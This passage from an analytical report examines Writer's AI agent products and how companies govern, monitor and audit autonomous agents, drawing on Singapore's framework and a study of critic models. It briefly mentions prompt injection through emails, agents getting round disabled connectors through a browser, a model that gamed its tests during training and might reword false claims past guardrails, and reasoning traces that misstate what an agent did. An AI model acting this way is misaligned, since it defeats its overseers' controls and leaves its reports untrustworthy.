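| Human mandate | Can you prove that every action fits the company's values and goals? | Measures of business performance |

Auditing a commitment requires a test that the company could fail. For containment, an auditor can tell an agent to open a forbidden file and time how long employees take to shut the agent down. For explainability, the auditor can pick 50 past actions at random and ask employees to trace each to the request that started it. For observability, the auditor can introduce a fault and wait for the alert. The compact sets no pass mark for any of these tests, and no test could give a board the certainty that Habib asks about.

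Habib wants transparency about why an agent operates as it does, but an auditor can check only the weaker form in the playbook, which is a record of the agent's data sources, objectives and tools. The auditor would have to check that record repeatedly. Writer's *Don't fly blind* warns that agents with adaptive memory change as they learn, and that most teams audit them only once.

The last two commitments mostly leave open how a company could show it had kept them. Training records show that a course took place, not whether the company is investing in its people. For the human mandate, Writer suggests measures such as how long a case takes to resolve and how much it costs to serve a customer, but an AI agent could improve both by wrongly rejecting insurance claims.

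Outsiders audit Writer itself. Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report* checks for specific disclosures and gives the company a point for describing how it acquires training data, for example. In 2025 Writer also announced international certifications for security, privacy and responsible AI. These provide little information about agents that customers build on the platform.

The playbook also claims too much when it states that Writer's system of linking models to company documents "guarantees" accurate output. On FailSafeQA, Palmyra-Fin failed 4% of the time even with the right document and a clearly worded question.

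### Official guidance since the compact

Habib's complaint about existing rulebooks had some basis. On 22 January 2026 Singapore released a governance framework for AI agents. In its announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the ministry MDDI presented it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for companies. That claim may be overstated, since the government was promoting its own work and the framework cites a 2025 World Economic Forum report on agents. But the framework does turn many of Habib's questions into procedures.

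The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, revised in May after feedback from more than 60 companies, recommends limits that work even if the agent doesn't follow instructions. If an agent shouldn't use a tool, the company should block its access rather than rely on an instruction in the prompt, which may fail. The same approach explains how Habib could say that agents don't reliably follow rules while Writer promised "non-negotiable" boundaries, since software outside the agent enforces them.

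Under the framework, the organisation that deployed an agent and the people who oversee it are accountable for its mistakes. The framework suggests duties for leaders, product teams, security teams and users, and recommends giving every agent its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. A new model or a modified tool should trigger a review, which addresses Habib's "ghosts". Nobody should be able to delete the records of an agent's failures.

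The framework also offers a different way to decide which work to give agents. Habib had sorted tasks largely by whether anyone was already doing them. Dayos, a software company in one of the framework's case studies, sorted its internal IT requests by how much harm an error would do, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles the safest 60%, such as password resets, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent doesn't touch the riskiest 10%, which include security changes. Under this approach, the hotel chain's agent might rewrite a page description by itself but need approval to change a room price, which is hard to reverse once guests have booked.

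In another case study, the consultancy Knovel tested whether a property company's system leaked information to users who were not authorised to see it. Knovel logged in through seven accounts with different access rights, asked increasingly indirect questions about four areas of the business, and compared the answers with those given to authorised users.

IMDA recommends tracking how often human reviewers reject an agent's actions and how long they take to decide. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers are approving everything without looking, or that the agent is good. An insurer could find out which by adding a few claims with known errors to the queue.

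The framework fills much of the gap that Habib described, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, even though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Each company decides how much remaining risk it will tolerate. Data-protection regulators in France, Britain and Spain have also published material on agents, according to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*.

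No regulator can yet fully answer Habib's question about why an agent acts as it does. Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, and Writer's replays show an agent's decisions step by step. But IMDA warns that the written reasoning may not accurately explain what the agent did.

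## More autonomous agents and the evidence on their safeguards, July 2025 to 2026

On 29 July 2025 Writer launched Action Agent, which could browse the web, write and run code, and deliver finished reports, spreadsheets and websites. Writer already offered hundreds of agents for set workflows, but Action Agent worked out its own steps from a request. Customers got it in beta at no extra cost.

### How Action Agent works

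Every Action Agent session runs in a sandbox, which *Say hello to Action Agent* (AlShikh, 2025) described as a real Linux computer with its own files and command line, separate from the user's machine and network. The agent, which ran on Palmyra X5, breaks a request into steps and saves them as a to-do list that the user can read. It carries out each step and checks the result. If something went wrong, it revises the list and tries another way. It keeps working after the user closes the app.

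Suppose the phone shop asks for a comparison of the NovaPhone with five rivals. If a manufacturer's page won't load, the agent gets an error and can look for the specifications elsewhere. But if the page loads and shows last year's battery life, the agent gets no error. AlShikh wrote that the agent also judges whether it did each task right, but he gave no figures on how often this check catches a plausible mistake.

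The agent had dozens of tools at launch. Writer (2025) announced that the agent would soon have more than 600, across 80 business platforms, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI systems to other software. These tools could change data as well as read it. Matan-Paul Shetrit, Writer's head of product, told VentureBeat that the agent could also write its own tool when it lacked one for a task.

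### What the safeguards leave open

If the agent deletes the wrong file or installs a malicious program, the sandbox confines the harm to a temporary machine. Habib demonstrated this setup for Semafor. *Startup Writer builds corporate AI agent that doesn’t go off-script* (2025) reported that the AI had full control of its virtual computers, which would be extremely dangerous on a company laptop. Semafor's example of a suitable job was to visit seven websites each morning, put certain information into a chart and email it to someone. But the email leaves the sandbox, so isolation doesn't help if the chart is wrong or the agent attaches a confidential file.

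For actions outside the sandbox, Writer relied mainly on permissions. In Shetrit's example, an administrator lets an agent post messages to Slack, the workplace chat service, but not delete them. This prevents deletions, but the agent can still post the wrong battery life. Permissions are also harder to enforce when an agent can write tools. If an administrator switches off a connector but the agent can log in to the same service through a browser, the restriction achieves little, so the company also has to control passwords and network access.

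Semafor worried more about the employees. Some might automate more than they should, or get around security restrictions, and their employers would then have to decide whether to fire or promote them.

In her launch post, *From execution to supervision*, Habib (2025) argued that agents were making the execution of work abundant and that companies' new bottleneck was directing and governing it. Every employee would become a manager, delegating tasks to agents and stepping in when needed. Eight months earlier she had expected people to spend less time inspecting AI's work, so this was a sensible change of emphasis. In her example, the agent cut a review of clinical data and competitors for a pharmaceutical company from two weeks to ten minutes. If the original review took 80 hours of work and checking it takes a tenth as long, the check takes eight hours while the rest of the job takes minutes,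 and a company would be tempted to skip the check to save that time.

Habib promised that customers would know what the agent did, "why, and what triggered it". A log can show what the agent did and what triggered it, but it cannot reliably show why the agent did it.

### The launch scores

Writer reported that Action Agent scored 61% on Level 3 of GAIA, the hardest part of a benchmark for general AI assistants, ahead of OpenAI's Deep Research and the agent Manus. The company also reported that Action Agent led the Computer Use Benchmark (CUB), which covers tasks in six industries, with 10.4%.

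Both were leading scores by Writer's account, but neither suggests that a company could leave Writer's agent to do difficult work unsupervised. It failed about four in ten of the hardest GAIA tasks, and the best computer-use agent on the CUB leaderboard earned about a tenth of the possible score. The figures also don't show whether the agent fails the same tasks each time. A company can keep it away from tasks it consistently fails, but if the failures vary between runs, success on a task is little protection against failure the next time. Writer has since replaced both the agent and the model behind it, so the scores are out of date.

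In the announcement, Habib called the launch "a significant step toward AGI in the enterprise". Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and an agent that scored 10.4% on computer tasks was far from that. Habib used the term more loosely. She had told Runtime in March that AGI "doesn't mean God" but "means super, super good", a definition too vague to test her claim against.

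### The MIT entry

Outside researchers have catalogued what Writer disclosed about the product. The AI Agent Index's *Action Agent* entry, on an MIT website, records the following.

| Field | What the entry records |
|---|---|
| Model | Writer's own Palmyra, listed as open source |
| Inputs and actions | Internet, user's request and documents; replies and connectors to other apps |
| Autonomy | Level 3: plans, then asks the user to confirm or change the plan |
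| Stopping | User can pause or stop it at any time |
| Records of its steps | None in chat mode; unsure about agent mode |
| Memory | None between sessions |
| Containment | Temporary sandbox, wiped after each session; limits on outgoing network access |
| Standards | Certifications for security, privacy and AI management, among others |
| Identifying itself as AI | Not to people; to other software only when connecting through MCP |
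| Usage monitoring | None found |
| AI safety or trust framework | None found |
| Risks evaluated; internal safety tests | None found |
| Outside tests, audits or trial attacks | None found |
| Benchmark performance | None found |
| Rewards for reporting security flaws | None found |
| Known incidents | None found |

Writer had published two benchmark scores on launch day, so "None found" can't mean that nothing exists. The entry doesn't define "safety framework", date the search or record a reply from Writer. It mentions separate chat and agent modes, which Writer introduced that November, so the researchers probably did their search after that. Writer could argue that its Agentic Compact is a safety framework, but the compact wouldn't qualify under a definition that required test results or pass marks.

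Writer's announcement and AlShikh's post include performance scores but no safety test results, such as how often the agent obeys instructions hidden in a web page.

Two other rows concern supervision. Writer promised a complete, searchable audit trail, but the researchers couldn't confirm that it existed, perhaps because they lacked an administrator's account. The agent's lack of memory is a protection, because whatever goes wrong in one session can't change its behaviour in the next. Such carry-over was the central danger of self-evolving models.

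### Work that starts without a person

According to the Index, the user could correct Action Agent's plan before it began work. Over the next year, Writer added ways to run an agent with nobody present to correct its plan.

On 18 November 2025, Writer combined Action Agent and its chatbot into Writer Agent. *Introducing WRITER Agent* (Jwo, 2025) describes two of the new features, playbooks, which are reusable sets of instructions in ordinary language, and routines, which run playbooks on a schedule. Administrators could list permitted and forbidden websites, decide which teams could use each connector and which actions it allowed, and review sessions the system flagged. Jwo, who managed the product, acknowledged that agents need access to more data and systems to be useful, and that this access increases the risk.

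Habib described the benefit in SiliconANGLE's *Writer upgrades agentic AI capabilities with new AI agent for enterprise work* (2025) as the difference between one sales rep asking a chatbot for an email and a company ensuring that 1,000 reps send compliant, on-brand ones. Sharing a playbook makes it more important to check its contents, because if it contains the wrong battery life, all 1,000 reps may send it. Checking is also easier, since a reviewer can catch the error by reading any one of those emails.

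In 2026 Writer added event triggers, which start an agent when something happens in another system, such as a sales call ending, an email arriving or a deadline approaching. Writer also released a connector that could read and change pages in Adobe's publishing system, so an agent could go from a trigger to a published page. For the phone shop, an email from the manufacturer might prompt the agent to update the NovaPhone's page. An outsider could exploit this by hiding instructions in an email, since the agent can now read them without an employee first opening the message and asking for help with it.

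Triggers came with controls that included separate permissions for each team, logs of the tools an agent called and the guardrails applied, and a way to send those logs to the monitoring service Datadog. Customers could also hold their own encryption keys. The permissions could stop an agent that reads outside email from publishing anything. The logs, like those in AI HQ, help only after an agent has acted, and the keys protect stored data but don't make an agent's actions safer.

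Palmyra X6 followed on 13 August 2026. Writer said the model could work towards a single goal for up to eight hours unattended without drifting off task, but it didn't describe the test behind this claim. X6 produces 82 tokens a second, so eight hours of continuous output would be about 2.4 million tokens, or roughly 1.8 million words. At 250 words a minute, a supervisor would need almost 120 hours to read it. A real job would include pauses, but nobody will supervise such an agent by reading everything it writes. A company would have to choose when the agent must stop for approval, most obviously just before it publishes, sends or deletes something.

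### What one customer did

New American Funding, a mortgage lender, used Writer for social media and email copy. Karen Rodriguez, its senior content marketing manager, said in Digiday's *Despite the hype, agentic AI isn’t ready to take the brand controls* that the technology wasn't ready to go straight from generation to publication. Staff reviewed most of the content before it was published. Yet in SiliconANGLE's report on Writer Agent, Rodriguez praised the product as a shift to AI that "does it for you".

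The two statements are compatible. Rodriguez told Digiday that content that used to take her days to write, edit and clear with the legal department could now be ready the same day. Her team got most of the speed while keeping the review, which a mortgage lender has legal reasons to keep. One customer's account can't show what the others do, but hers fits Habib's picture of employees as supervisors better than it fits Writer's advertising for agents that start and finish work on their own.

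### A model with unknown training data

X6 also tests one of Habib's older arguments. When Runtime asked in March 2025 why Writer built its own models, she answered that they were "the only enterprise grade ones". She said so-called open-source models were really open weight. Anyone can download such a model's parameters, but they don't reveal what it was trained on. Writer couldn't give Goldman Sachs or UnitedHealthcare information about training data, she argued, if it didn't know what the data contained.

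Seventeen months later, Writer built X6 by further training GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. NVIDIA's page for GLM-5.2 lists the size of the training data and the methods of collecting and labelling it as undisclosed. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, also reports that Z.ai didn't disclose the data. X6 therefore doesn't meet the standard for enterprise use that Habib set in 2025.

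Writer answers that X6 runs entirely on American infrastructure and is distinct from GLM's developers, according to a summary of VentureBeat's *Writer says its new Palmyra X6 model cuts AI agent costs*. Customers would want to hear this because GLM's developer, Z.ai, is a blacklisted company (James, 2026, *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*). Using American infrastructure also meets part of Habib's original case, which cited control over where data is stored and how long Writer keeps it. But it doesn't change the data GLM was trained on. Writer trained X6 on a small synthetic dataset, using a method meant to preserve the base model's general abilities, so most of X6's knowledge presumably still comes from Z.ai's data.

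The Batch reports that GLM-5.2 gamed its tests during training more often than its predecessor had, and that Z.ai added a filter against it. A customer might reasonably ask whether X6 inherited this behavior and would, for instance, reword a false claim until it passes a guardrail.

Writer gave inconsistent accounts of the training data even for its own models. Shetrit told SiliconANGLE (2025) that Writer had trained Palmyra X5 entirely on synthetic data, but Writer's disclosure to Stanford CRFM also listed public internet data and licensed data.

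Habib's standard was probably too strict. For marketing copy, thorough tests of how a model behaves may matter more than a list of its sources. Writer tested X6 on nine kinds of work, and it averaged 0.87, against 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.8. But Writer ran those tests itself, and the lead is small. Writer Agent now also lets administrators choose models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the company no longer treats Palmyra as the only acceptable option.

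### When stepping in makes things worse

If people can't watch an agent for eight hours, another model might watch it and intervene if it seems likely to fail. Writer's researchers tested this idea in *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026), which AlShikh co-wrote, and got a discouraging result. They trained a small model as a critic that reads an agent's steps and predicts whether it will fail. Given one sample from a failing run and one from a successful run, the critic rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time.

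When the critic put the chance of failure above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it retry, or left the action in place and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times in a run of at most 15 actions. Vasudev and colleagues tested both methods on three models, each with and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence. They used three benchmarks: 100 questions that require several facts (HotPotQA), 30 GAIA tasks and 202 simulated household chores (ALFWorld). The table compares the agent's success rate on its own with its best result among the four versions.

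| Agent's model | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

An intervention by the critic can rescue a run that would have failed or spoil one that would have succeeded. Let *p* be the agent's failure rate without the critic, *r* the share of failures that the critic rescues and *d* the share of successes that it spoils. The critic changes the success rate by *pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*).

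Suppose an insurer's agent handles 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong. A critic that corrects a quarter of those errors fixes 25 claims. If it also makes 5% of the 900 correct decisions wrong, it adds 45 errors, and the insurer ends up with 20 more wrong decisions. At these rates, the critic would help only if the agent got more than about 17% of claims wrong.

Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent often already had the right answer. After a single undo, it might abandon that answer and start an unnecessary search, which set off more interventions. A larger critic didn't predict failures any better. More detailed feedback made MiniMax's results even worse, at 24.7% on HotPotQA.

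Vasudev and colleagues recommend that a company run a trial of 50 to 100 tasks, with and without the critic, before turning the critic on. Their 50-task trial on ALFWorld gave a rescue rate of about 12% and a spoiling rate of about 56%, so the critic would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. The agent failed 89% of the time, and the critic did help. But since only about one task in ten succeeded without the critic, the 56% is based on very few cases. A trial of an agent good enough to sell would have too few failures to measure the rescue rate well.

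The paper's alternative is to run a task twice and pick the better result. With a perfect judge, this would add 6.7 to 11 points on HotPotQA according to the detailed results, though the text gives a higher range. Perfect failure prediction would add only 4 to 8 points. Running a task twice works for a report written in a sandbox but not for an email the agent has already sent, which is another reason to require approval before sending.

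The critic's 94% may also overstate how well it detects failing runs. The figure pools samples from different tasks, so a critic could score well by recognising hard tasks rather than runs that are going wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examines how much of a predictor's accuracy remains when researchers compare good and bad runs of the same task by the same model. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a study of coding agents, recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, a test that Writer's critic mostly failed.

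These results concern automatic corrections to fairly short tasks, and they count every failure equally, though a company might accept 20 more unfinished jobs to prevent one disastrous payment. They also do not show that people make poor supervisors. They do undermine the assumption that accurate alerts make a system safer, and Writer deserves credit for publishing them while selling supervision tools.

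### Measuring outcomes and cost

An earlier Writer paper, *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents* (AlShikh, Ali and colleagues, 2025), proposed eleven measures that companies could use to judge agents by results, including the share of goals completed, recovery from errors and business value per dollar. The researchers simulated 3,000 task results for four types of agent by assigning each type a typical level of performance and adding random variation. The "hybrid" type completed the most goals, 88.8%, but the ranking largely reflects the researchers' assumptions. They acknowledged that the measures needed testing on real agents.

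One measure, the autonomy index, is the share of steps completed without human intervention. An agent that needs help on five of 50 steps scores 90%. Approval steps count as interventions, so the phone shop's agent would score lower if an employee had to approve each page before publication. The scorecard has no measures of safety, which were left for future work, so a company that followed it would have a reason to remove its checks.

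By August 2026 Habib's public argument had moved to cost. The Next Web's *Writer bets on cheaper AI agents with Palmyra X6* quoted her as saying that enterprises were "absolutely sick of chasing the next benchmark" and wanted "flattening cost". The controls released with X6 had a similar focus, letting administrators see who used which playbooks, manage the playbooks' ownership and status, and set alerts and limits on spending. Clear ownership helps when something goes wrong. A spending limit will eventually stop an agent stuck in a loop, but it won't prevent one from publishing the wrong price, because that takes very few tokens.
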